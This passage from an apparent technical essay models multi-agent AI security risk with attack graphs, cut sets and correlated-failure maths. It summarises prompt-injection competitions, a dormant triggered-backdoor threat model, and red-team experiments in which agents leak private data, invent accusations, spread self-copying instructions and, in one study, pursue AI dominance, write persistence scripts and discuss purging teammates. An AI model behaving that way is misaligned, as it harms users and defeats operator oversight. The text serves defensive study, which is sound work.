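Taking the highest value is correct if the attacker can try only one route and picks the best. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models cyberattack methods that can be tried together differently from those an attacker must choose between. An attacker who can easily send an email and plant a web page doesn't need to choose. ATAG's scores are therefore more useful for finding the worst single route than for estimating how safe a system is.

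ATAG also scores each agent by multiplying the success rate of attacks on its model by its number of links. The number of links is a rough measure of how much harm the agent could do. In the office, this score would rank the Planner, with three links, above the Coder, with two, even though only the Coder can run programs.

### Bayesian attack graphs

Network-security researchers developed Bayesian attack graphs, which count every route and handle shared steps correctly. Each node has a table giving its chance of compromise for every combination of compromised and uncompromised nodes that lead to it. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, fill in the tables with two rules. If a step needs several conditions, its probability is zero unless all of them hold. If any one of several compromised neighbours is enough,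 the attack fails only if none of them passes it on.

For the Planner, two compromised neighbours give a chance of 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. The whole calculation is:

| Reader | Researcher | Chance of this combination | Chance that the Planner is then compromised | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | Compromised | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.045 |
| Compromised | Safe | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Safe | Compromised | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
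| Safe | Safe | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.235, as before. An investigator can also use the table to reason backwards. If the Planner is compromised, the chance that the Reader is compromised too rises from 0.3 to (0.045 + 0.12) ÷ 0.235, or about 0.70. For the Researcher it rises from 0.2 to only about 0.49, so the investigator should probably check the mail first.

Listing every combination soon becomes impossible. Four agents have 16 combinations, but 40 nodes have about a trillion, and Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate that storing their probabilities would take 8,192 gigabytes. Better methods work through the graph in pieces. If branches share no steps, a program can finish one branch and carry forward a single probability. Otherwise, it has to keep a table of every combination of the shared nodes until it has processed everything that depends on them. Each extra node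 doubles the table, so a table for 30 shared nodes has about a billion entries. The general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

The team's preferred method, the junction tree, groups related nodes and passes results between the groups. It handled artificial graphs with hundreds of nodes and worked best on networks made of separate clusters. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Lupu, 2016) extended the analysis to thousands of nodes by computing approximate answers. Its method passes estimates between neighbouring nodes until they settle, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

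Many agent systems are small enough for exact calculation; the median project in Wang and colleagues' sample had 28 links. The assumptions behind the tables are a more serious problem. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that exploiting a flaw on one machine does not change the chance of exploiting the same flaw on another, and that attackers do not improve during an attack. Neither assumption fits agents that all run on one model and read text that an attacker can keep rewriting.

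### When one weakness decides several steps

If an attack route has three independent steps that each work 30% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. But if all three agents run on the same model, and the attacker's text either always works on that model or never does, then text that gets past the first agent also gets past the other two. The route then succeeds with probability 0.3, which is about 11 times as high.

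This is the most extreme form of common-cause failure. Most real cases probably fall between this and full independence. Reliability engineers describe them with a beta-factor model, which attributes a fraction of the failures to a shared cause that makes every component fail at once and treats the rest as independent. For three steps with a probability of 0.3 each, the model gives the following results.

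| Fraction due to a shared cause | Chance that all three steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 |
| 0.10 | 0.051 |
| 0.25 | 0.088 |
| 0.50 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0.300 |

A shared cause behind only a tenth of the failures nearly doubles the risk. With separate routes, a shared cause lowers the risk instead. If the 200 routes at 1% each all depended on the same weakness, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one worked would be 1% instead of 87%. Assuming independence can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

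Multiplying the success rates of the steps along a route gives the right answer, even when the steps are related, if the analyst measures each step using attacks that have already passed the earlier ones. Multiplying rates measured separately can give the wrong answer when the steps are related. ATAG multiplies separate rates from its database, and both of its test applications ran every agent on the same model. Murray and colleagues faced a similar problem with ordinary cyberattacks, where an attacker who has found one way to move between machines can often use it again. They asked experts for a single probability covering every use of a tactic in an attack, which was simpler than estimating each use but less precise.

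### How often models fail together

The best evidence on attacks comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, most of them from 2025, by hiding instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. An attack usually counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and leave this out of its reply to the user.

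Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. But when the team reran successful attacks on the same models, those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Suppose an attacker's text has to take over two agents that both run on Opus 4.5. If the two attempts were independent, the chance of success would be 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000. If text that has worked once works again half the time, the chance is one in 400. It may be lower than that for two agents with different jobs, because the reruns repeated the same task.

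Copies of a model can also share a random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, or the worked examples in their prompts. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had one model answer a set of questions repeatedly and tested whether particular questions tended to go right or wrong together. Ali found no detectable pattern when the answers were independent draws, but a pattern appeared when all the answers in one pass used the same seed or the same worked examples. Engineers can vary both without changing the model.

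Using different models helps against some attacks much more than others. Of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, 44% to 81% also worked on each of the other models. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5, though 25% to 64% of them worked on other vulnerable models. A single correlation between two models wouldn't show this difference. When a route passes through several models, text that beats the most resistant one will often beat the rest, so multiplying their separate success rates will underestimate the chance that an attack gets past all of them.

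Related models can also share weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, found similar weaknesses in models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that a large model's weaknesses may pass to every smaller model trained to imitate it. Two agents could then share a flaw even if their models have different names and developers.

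There is more evidence on mistakes that no attacker caused, and most of it shows that they are strongly correlated across models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Their paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that this agreement was higher between accurate models and between models with the same developer or underlying design. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

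In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer can mislead unrelated models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by comparing each pair's agreement with how often the remaining models agree on the same wrong answer to the same question. This helps explain why two models fail together. The raw agreement is also important for estimating the risk of a whole system, because agents that check each other's work face the same question.

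Correlated mistakes weaken majority votes. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining programs from five models by vote brought less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. Knight and Leveson had earlier found that programs written separately by people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

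Voting was more successful in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026). Three agents on different models read official web pages listing the hazards of chemicals, and a voting program kept each hazard that most of them reported. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 cases in which a single agent failed. If the two weaker agents had failed independently, they should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. This is weak evidence about how the agents' failures are related, because one agent's failures all came from a single chemical and the other's from three. That part of the test used seven chemicals, so there was a 4 in 7 chance that the first agent's chemical would not be among the other's three.

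The voting program can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that if it failed 5% of the time, the whole system would fail in 8.3% to 10.8% of cases, hardly better than the middle model alone. Their estimates changed little when they varied the fraction of failures due to a shared cause. But they applied this fraction to the failure rate of the best agent, which almost never failed, so their estimates cannot account for cases where the two weaker agents make the same mistake and outvote the best one.

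Using different models offers no protection if every agent works from the same bad evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives two examples, a corrupted search index and a shared tool. In the office, the Reader and the Researcher could run on unrelated models and still give the Planner the same false price if both took it from the same faulty database.

### Where the numbers come from

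Older attack graphs often relied on rough guesses. Singhal and Ou converted a standard rating of attack complexity into a probability: 0.2 for high complexity, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for low. Users had to supply other values, such as a 0.8 chance that a careless secretary would visit a malicious website. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that standard severity scores were not designed as probabilities, and recommend using the part of the score that measures how easy a flaw is to exploit.

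Researchers can measure success rates on language models, but a rate may apply only to the conditions of the test. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. It also varied with the agent's work, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen and 8.9% when it used other tools. Rates also go out of date as new models replace old ones. When the team reran a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

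An attack's success depends on the attacker as well as the model. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly what action they had to cause. Real attackers often lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates are averages over people of very different skill, so an expert might do better. The competition also excluded multi-turn attacks, in which an attacker could respond to what the agent does.

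Attackers can also try again. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, as the competition shows. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same independent chance and people had spread their efforts evenly, attacks would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios. They succeeded in 13 of the 37, or 35%. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others. An average rate would then underestimate the risk at a system's weak points and overestimate it at its strong ones.

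For every model, the attackers' successes kept rising roughly in line with their attempts, and for some models they rose faster after people discovered a method that worked. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes in wording. A success probability measured before anyone knew of that template would have been too low afterwards.

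When analysts have no measurements, they ask experts for estimates. Murray and colleagues did this for one of their nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, asking nine specialists to make estimates, discuss them and estimate again. For the other eight, they used language models instead of experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

Homer and colleagues argue that imprecise probabilities are still useful for comparisons. The difference between 30% and 35% may not be meaningful, but the difference between 30% and 90% probably is. Some comparisons do not depend on the exact inputs. In the office, halving the chance that the Planner compromises the Coder always halves the Coder's total risk, here from 0.094 to 0.047. Halving the chance that mail compromises the Reader reduces the Coder's risk only to 0.067, because the web route remains. The first change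 is better whatever the true probabilities are, as long as the web route has some chance of working.

### From a failure path to residual risk

A probability does not show how much harm an attack would do. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a way to combine likelihood, harm and the effect of safeguards into a score for residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. They first describe a failure as a path through seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, computing, actions, the environment and timing. At each layer on the path, something goes wrong in one of five ways, such as corruption or delay. The score for the path is:

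R = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) ÷ K

F is how often the threat occurs, Rᵢ is how easily it can reach the system, and E is how easily an attacker can exploit it. S is the severity of the final outcome, and A is how far the damage spreads on the way to that outcome. K measures how well the safeguards work, and equals the chance of a catastrophe without them divided by the chance with them. If safeguards cut the chance from 40% to 20%, K is 2 and the score halves.

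Karim and colleagues calculate K with a Markov model, in which a system moves at random, at rates the analyst chooses, between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. They apply the method to a warehouse robot with a corrupted sensor and to a bank's agent with a corrupted loan record, over 0.75 seconds. The table's chances without safeguards follow from their other figures.

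| | Warehouse robot | Bank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without safeguards | 0.773 | 0.299 |
| Chance of catastrophe with safeguards | 0.506 | 0.223 |
| K | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Severity × spread of damage | 1,800,000 × 1.65 | 900,000 × 1.25 |
| Residual-risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |

Karim and colleagues intend the scores only for comparison, not as amounts of money or numbers of injuries. The comparison depends heavily on the inputs. The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank agent's, almost entirely because its assumed severity multiplied by its assumed spread is 2.64 times as high. In 5,000 simulated runs with uncertain inputs, the robot's average score was about 2.6 million, but one run in 20 gave more than 6.8 million.

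Karim and colleagues also add a penalty for time a system spends in a degraded state that nobody can observe. The penalty is negligible over 0.75 seconds, but it became the largest part of the score when they modelled a 12-hour hospital shift. It could matter for agents that store a planted instruction and act on it much later.

The formula treats the factors in its numerator as independent. Karim and colleagues list this as a limitation, and note that the framework scores one path at a time and does not yet cover overlapping safeguards in systems of several agents. Scoring a single path can misstate how much a safeguard helps overall, as the office system shows. Suppose a new mail filter halves the chance that hostile mail compromises the Reader. If compromise of the Coder counts as the catastrophe, the risk on the mail route falls from 0.06 to 0.03, so K is 2. The filter does nothing on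 the web route, so K there is 1. The Coder's overall risk falls from 0.094 to 0.067, so its overall K is only 1.4.

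## Cut sets: which controls close every route

To rule out an attack, a defender has to close every route to the attacker's goal. A cut set is a set of steps whose removal does this. It is minimal if putting any one step back would reopen a route.

Suppose the attacker wants to compromise the Coder in the office system. The mail route and the web route both use the step from the Planner to the Coder, so that step is a cut set by itself. Every other minimal cut set combines one earlier step from each route, such as blocking both outside mail and web pages. Each route has two earlier steps, so there are four such pairs and five minimal cut sets in all. Blocking the Reader alone is not a cut, because the web route does not go through the Reader.

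A cut set applies to only one goal. If the attacker's goal is the Reader, perhaps for the mail it can see, hostile mail reaches the Reader directly, while a web attack has to go through the Coder and the notes file. Closing the step from the Planner to the Coder would then stop only the web route.

### Finding the cheapest cut

The Planner's job is to give the Coder orders, so the company cannot block them. It could have a person approve each order, but that takes time. Every control takes some staff time, and the defender wants the cut set that takes the least in total. The figures here, in hours per week, are invented.

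| Step to close | Cost |
|---|---|
| Mail to the Reader | 9 |
| Reader to the Planner | 6 |
| Web pages to the Researcher | 5 |
| Researcher to the Planner | 3 |
| Planner to the Coder | 8 |

The quickest pair takes 6 + 3 = 9 hours, so approving the Planner's orders is better at 8. A large graph has too many cut sets to list, so software treats each control's hours as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the largest flow it can send from the outside to the goal. All of that flow has to cross every cut, so no cut can take fewer hours than the flow. A theorem guarantees that the largest flow equals the hours needed for the quickest cut. In the office, six units through the Reader and two through the Researcher fill the last pipe, which proves that no cut takes less than 8 hours. If approving orders took 10 hours, the largest flow would be 9 and the quickest cut would be to block both agents'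 reports.

This calculation is fast, but it assumes that each control closes only one link. Suppose a single screening service took 7 hours a week and blocked both hostile mail and hostile web pages. That would be the cut that takes the least time, but a program that counted the hours for each link separately would miss it. The general task is to choose the smallest set of controls that touches every route. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) proved that this task is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem and gave a fast method whose answer is within a known factor of the best. Sheyner and Wing also use approximate answers in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, because the exact problem is NP-complete.

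Some overlapping controls are still easy to handle. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) shows that one flow calculation is enough if the controls at each agent are nested. For example, pausing an agent stops everything it sends, including its commands to a particular device. Revoking a login that several agents share is harder because it removes links in different parts of the graph. Airlock tries every combination of up to 12 such controls and uses a general optimisation program for larger cases.

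### Cutting a system while it runs

Airlock is software that contains a fault after an alarm. It records what each agent has read and traces where the bad output went. It then looks for the set of controls that would cut the affected agents off from the actions that need protection while stopping the least healthy work, based on an estimate for each control.

Zhan and colleagues tested Airlock on a smart-home service with three agents. A planning agent wrote a faulty schedule, an assistant used it to control a lamp, and a third agent ran other devices without reading it. The alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. With no response, 13 more wrong lamp commands went through. Blocking the planning agent's output still let 13 through, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking every device command protected the lamp but also stopped the third agent. Airlock's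 minimum cut removed only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so no more wrong lamp commands went through and the third agent kept running normally.

The assistant kept giving people wrong answers about the schedule, roughly 33 per run, because the researchers had not listed answers among the things to protect.

A cut in a running system also has to take effect in time. Airlock counts a control only if it is expected to arrive before the action it is meant to stop. When Zhan and colleagues delayed the control messages, a version of Airlock that ignored these deadlines let a harmful action through in one of 12 runs. Airlock failed when its central record could not keep up. In a test with 63 sites, harmful actions got through after the alarm in 21 of 22 runs.

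### A dormant instruction in many agents

Cut sets can also show which combinations of controls would stop an attack on a whole population of agents. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) considers a hidden rule that does nothing until a later signal activates it, causing many agents to start destroying data at the same time. Matsuoka calls this "Order 66", after the *Star Wars* command that turns an army of clones against its own commanders.

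The attack needs six conditions, whichever way it spreads:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I, implant | A harmful conditional rule is present in the model, its memory or its software |
| D, dormancy | The rule survives until the attacker needs it |
| T, trigger | Something the agent observes activates the rule |
| A, authority | The surrounding software lets the agent carry out the harmful action |
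| W, target | Something valuable is within reach of that action |
| U, failed recovery | Detection, containment and recovery do not keep the damage from becoming widespread |

The attack must also reach enough agents, and Matsuoka describes three routes. In the first, the rule is in a model or add-on before release (R_I), and a trigger later reaches many of the agents that use it (R_T). In the second, clean agents pick up the rule after release, for instance from a shared memory (R_S), and a trigger again reaches many of them (R_T). In the third, affected agents pass the attack to other agents (R_P). If C stands for all six core conditions together, the attack happens when:

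C and [(R_I and R_T) or (R_S and R_T) or R_P]

Matsuoka proves that this model has exactly eight minimal cut sets. Each of the six core conditions is a cut set by itself, because every route needs it. The other two are {R_T, R_P} and {R_I, R_S, R_P}. Both include R_P because removing it is the only way to close the agent-to-agent route without removing a core condition. The first two routes share R_T, so a defender can close them by removing either R_T or both R_I and R_S.

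Scanning models and add-ons before release removes at most R_I, so an attacker can still seed the rule afterwards. Blocking messages between agents as well removes R_P, but {R_I, R_P} is not a cut because the seeding route remains. Filtering outside prompts may stop a trigger from reaching many agents, but an affected agent can still pass the attack to its neighbours. A filter that recognised every trigger everywhere would remove T and close all three routes, but nobody knows how to build one, because a trigger can be an ordinary combination of words, a date or a particular tool.

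Matsuoka therefore puts more weight on A, W and U. A separate program can refuse a deletion without evaluating the agent's reason for it, and an offline backup survives regardless of what the agent believes. Removing U keeps the loss from becoming permanent or spreading across the whole population, but it does not save the first files an agent deletes.

### Which routes survive in four designs

Matsuoka applies the model to four designs, each with an assumed set of controls.

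| Design | Assumed conditions | What survives | Worst remaining outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only model on a local machine | No tools, logins or network, and no lasting memory between sessions | A hidden rule may activate, but no route reaches authority and a target | Misleading text, or a user who passes on secrets |
| Isolated agent with tools | A disposable workspace, fixed startup files, no contact with other agents, and a saved copy to restore | The rule can act locally, but neither a mass trigger nor agent-to-agent spread gets through | Loss of the workspace until someone restores it |
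| Networked agents with shared memory | Broad tools, shared logins, editable add-ons and no separate recovery system | All three routes | Destruction across many agents, and reinfection after repair |
| Hardened network | Signed releases, checks on memory writes and messages, minimal permissions and unalterable backups | No complete route, since controls outside the agents close each one in at least two places | A failure confined to one part of the system |

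The chat-only model and the hardened network could contain the same hidden rule as the shared-memory network. The designs differ in what an agent can do with the rule and how many agents the rule can reach. But the comparison is an exercise in logic, and Matsuoka did not build or attack the four systems. The hardened network is listed as safe on the assumption that its controls work.

### Evidence for a step and evidence for a chain

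Researchers have demonstrated nearly every part of this attack separately. They have trained models with hidden triggers, planted lasting rules in agents' memories and made instructions spread between agents. Matsuoka treats these results as evidence that each step is feasible, but not that anyone has completed the whole chain. The same applies to real incidents. In July 2025, an official release of Amazon's coding assistant contained a destructive instruction, but a syntax error stopped it from running. A few months later, a worm spread through ordinary software packages with code that could wipe a user's files. Neither attack used a dormant rule that a later signal activated in many agents, so even together they are not evidence of the complete chain. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case of it.

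The rule also applies to probabilities. In one experiment that Matsuoka cites, attackers got false memories into one model up to 99.8% of the time. When agents in tests later retrieved such a memory, they took the attacker's intended action 60% to 89% of the time. Multiplying these figures would leave out the chance that an agent retrieves the memory, and the success rate for the whole attack varied greatly with the model and the memory software. For the same reason, Matsuoka treats the formula for the three routes as a list of requirements and puts no probabilities into it.

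This makes the model more useful for choosing controls than for predicting an attack. A company can check whether its controls form a cut set without knowing how likely the attack is.

### What makes a cut hold

A control closes a step only if the agent cannot get past it, so an instruction to the agent is not enough. Matsuoka describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it on.

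The difference also shows up in experiments on instructions that spread between agents. In the AgentWorm study, which Matsuoka reviews, running agents in a disposable sandbox reduced complete infections to zero, while the most effective written warning only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. A one-paragraph warning did better in tests by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, cutting spread to near zero, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). But a warning works only if the model follows it, and an attacker can keep trying new wording. The sandbox's weakness is that people leave it off. None of the 82 public configurations in the AgentWorm survey had it enabled.

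*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) enforces a cut just before an agent uses a tool. It explains why checking an add-on in advance may not be enough. Suppose an add-on's code always sends an email, and its written instructions tell the model what to put in the message. A safe version and a version that leaks passwords can have identical code. If no other evidence distinguishes them, a reviewer has to restrict both or trust both. A program that runs just before the email is sent can see the actual message and stop it.

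PACE draws a graph of where the contents of each tool call came from and finds the minimum cut. Earlier steps have already happened, so it can cut only links in the proposed call, and it usually either allows or blocks the whole call. The guarantee covers only paths in the graph. A separate check looks for copied secrets but can miss one that the model has paraphrased or translated. The tested version could also restore a blocked call if the user's request authorised it, which can undo the cut. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, but most of the improvement came from checking what the user had authorised. The results are therefore better evidence for checking tool calls outside the model than for the cut itself.

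A cut can also fail because the analysis missed a link. Suppose the Coder rereads its own notes, and the Researcher has a login that lets it write to them. A web attack can then reach the Coder without going through the Planner, so approving the Planner's orders no longer closes every route. Links can return after someone removes them, too. Zhan and colleagues recount that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used shared logins for a software repository to make a message board. Staff wiped the repository, but new agents built another board within two days.

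### Controls that work some of the time

Many useful controls lower the probability of a step without removing it. Strictly, a set of such controls is not a cut set, however good each one is. Suppose each partial control in the office stops four out of five attacks that would otherwise get through. With the earlier invented probabilities, the chance of compromising the Coder is:

| Controls | One attempt | At least one success in 100 independent attempts |
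|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Partial controls on mail and web pages | 2.0% | 86% |
| Partial control on the Planner's orders | 1.9% | 85% |
| All three partial controls | 0.4% | 33% |
| A complete cut | 0% | 0% |

Partial controls help a lot against a single attempt but much less against a persistent attacker. The last column is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. The complete cut stays at zero whether or not they are.

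With partial controls, the defender has to find the set that lowers risk most for the money. *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022) gives each control a reduction in the probability of a step, a direct cost and an indirect cost such as downtime. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) has a small example in which a database can be reached by four routes and the defender can afford two of four controls. The defender could check every pair by hand, but that soon becomes impossible as the graph grows. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes such problems as often intractable. *Structured but Fragile* also points out that nobody can measure exactly how effective a control is, so the inputs are uncertain. A complete cut avoids that difficulty, provided that it really does block every route.

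Defenders can also plan for a control to fail. If the office blocks hostile mail, blocks hostile web pages and has someone approve the Planner's orders, any one of these can fail and the other two will still close both routes to the Coder. This works only if the controls do not fail together. Suppose the same language model screens the mail, the web pages and the Planner's orders, and any text that gets past it once gets past it again. Adding the check on orders would then leave the risk per attempt at 2.0% instead of lowering it to 0.4%.

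Shared logins cause the same problem. Matsuoka models authority and failed recovery as separate conditions, so a defender can remove either. But if an agent's login can also delete the backups, an attacker who gets past the limits on that login defeats both controls. Matsuoka therefore recommends keeping backup logins out of ordinary agents' reach and keeping at least one copy of the backups offline or under separate administration.

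## Transmission between agents in experiments

The office calculations assumed that a compromised Reader compromises the Planner half the time. That invented figure is a transmission probability, the chance that an affected agent passes its condition to a particular neighbour. Researchers have measured how text spreads between real language-model agents, but their experiments count different events as a success, so a rate from one of them cannot simply replace the 0.5.

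### Five stages of transmission

Suppose a compromised Reader sends the Planner a report containing a planted instruction, and the office software clears each agent's running text between jobs. Five stages must succeed for the instruction to take hold in the Planner and spread further. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

| Stage | What has to happen | Probability |
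|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The report reaches the Planner | 0.9 |
| Reading | The Planner opens it | 0.8 |
| Adoption | The Planner follows the instruction | 0.5 |
| Keeping | The Planner saves the instruction where it will find it again | 0.6 |
| Passing on | In a later job, the Planner sends the instruction to the Coder | 0.7 |

The Planner becomes compromised with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and it becomes a source of further spread with probability 0.36 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.15. An experimenter who put the text straight into the Planner's input and counted how often it obeyed would report 50%, which is correct for adoption but more than three times the probability of onward spread.

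Some systems skip a stage of transmission. An agent that forwards a message immediately after reading it does not need to save it, and when software puts every message directly into the model's input, the agent cannot choose whether to read it. The measured spread also depends on the period of measurement, because an instruction has more chances to spread in five jobs than in one.

Controls also act at different stages. A mail filter makes a flaw less likely to reach an agent, while a warning in the agent's instructions affects whether the agent adopts it. Checks on what agents save affect whether they keep the flaw, and a limit on outgoing messages affects whether they pass it on.

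### Self-copying content in 2024

Three laboratory demonstrations from 2024, run on models of that time, showed that content can lead a model to reproduce it. Researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit tested Morris II, named after the 1988 Morris internet worm, on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA (Elgan, *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*). Agent Smith used a single image, and Prompt Infection used text that passed from one agent to another. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that these attacks relied on shared memory that stored incoming text and images exactly as they arrived. The software therefore did the copying, so we learn less from the experiments about whether an agent would choose to save a message and pass it on. These attacks also differ from malware that uses AI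 to move between computers, because they spread a message rather than a program.

### Six hops on Microsoft's platform

Microsoft's *Red-teaming a network of agents*, published in April 2026, describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and each acted for a human user. A timer activated them every few minutes, and they could post in a forum, send direct messages, trade goods and transfer money. By the time of the tests, they had weeks of conversation history and had earned reputations through one another's votes. As protection, the platform already made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, limited their tool use, and removed access to certain tools from those with low reputations.

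Microsoft identified four risks that appear only when agents interact, and tested each with a staged attack. To test the first, propagation, the researchers sent one message to one agent and did nothing more. All six agents in the test group disclosed private data, chose another agent and forwarded the message. After six hops it came back to the first agent, and it kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used more than 100 model calls, at the expense of the agents' users.

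This test covered every stage except keeping, which hardly mattered because the agents forwarded the message during the same exchange. But six successes out of six do not establish a rate near 100%. If each agent had an independent 61% chance of passing the message on, all six would still do so about one time in 20. The six cases also came from a single message. Microsoft does not break the result down by model, which matters because an attack that worked only on GPT-4o would have very different implications from one that worked on every model on the platform.

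The second risk, amplification, involves a trusted agent's reputation. An attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. A comment shows that an agent read the claim but not that it adopted it, so the 42 commenters do not amount to 42 transmissions. The agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of the comments itself, and another agent called the thread a witch hunt.

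In the test of trust capture, the third risk, one attacker controlled three accounts that vouched for each other, so an agent that tried to check their story was still asking the attacker. One victim summarised its private conversations with five other agents. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions, which is the study's clearest case of an agent retaining what it was sent. Microsoft reports that many agents complied and some refused, but gives no counts.

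Microsoft calls the last risk invisibility. An attacker asked one agent to find out about another agent's user. That agent wrote its own, more convincing questions and obtained the user's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact over five messages. Nothing in its questions pointed to the attacker. A filter that searched for copies of the attacker's message would have found nothing after the first hop, even though the attack was continuing.

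A few agents slowed the attacks. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, even though its instructions included only a general line about protecting its user's private data. Another wrote a statement on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This suggests that caution may spread over the same links as an attack, but Microsoft had no comparison platform without these posts, so it is hard to know how many refusals they caused. Microsoft recommends limiting hops and sending rates and quarantining suspected outbreaks, but does not report testing any of these measures.

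### Teams of coding agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues at Anthropic and EPFL define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes agents pass it on once they adopt it. To find texts that did this, they ran an automated search that had a language model revise candidates over several rounds and kept the most successful ones. The transmission rates they report are for the best texts the search found, so they are useful for judging what an attacker could achieve but are little guide to how an ordinary message spreads.

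In the first experiment, six agents shared a workspace and a list of coding tasks, and each took 30 turns. One agent, the seed, started with instructions to spread an idea and could only send direct messages. The researchers tested two mostly harmless ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over people.

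After each run, a language model read every agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. Only a 3, for a file that clearly advocated the idea, counted as infection. An agent that adopted the idea but failed to record it would therefore count as uninfected. This was a problem with DeepSeek V3.2, which never wrote the AI welfare idea to its memory. The team attributes that mainly to the model's limited ability.

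The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas generally spread more easily than harmful ones.

When agents running on Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea of AI dominance, they abandoned their coding tasks. Some wrote scripts to make the idea persist or copy it into more files, and agents often discussed isolating or "purging" teammates that had not joined them. More serious actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent a command to the service that manages the cloud machine it ran on. None of this caused harm outside the test.

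Most of this spread came straight from the seed, which could message everyone repeatedly. In a second layout, the seed could reach only one agent, which could reach the rest. Spread was much lower there because the agent in the middle usually failed to pass the idea on. The search had tuned these texts for the first layout, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a high infection rate in a team where everyone hears from the seed is poor evidence that an idea can travel from agent to agent.

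### Chains that survive a memory wipe

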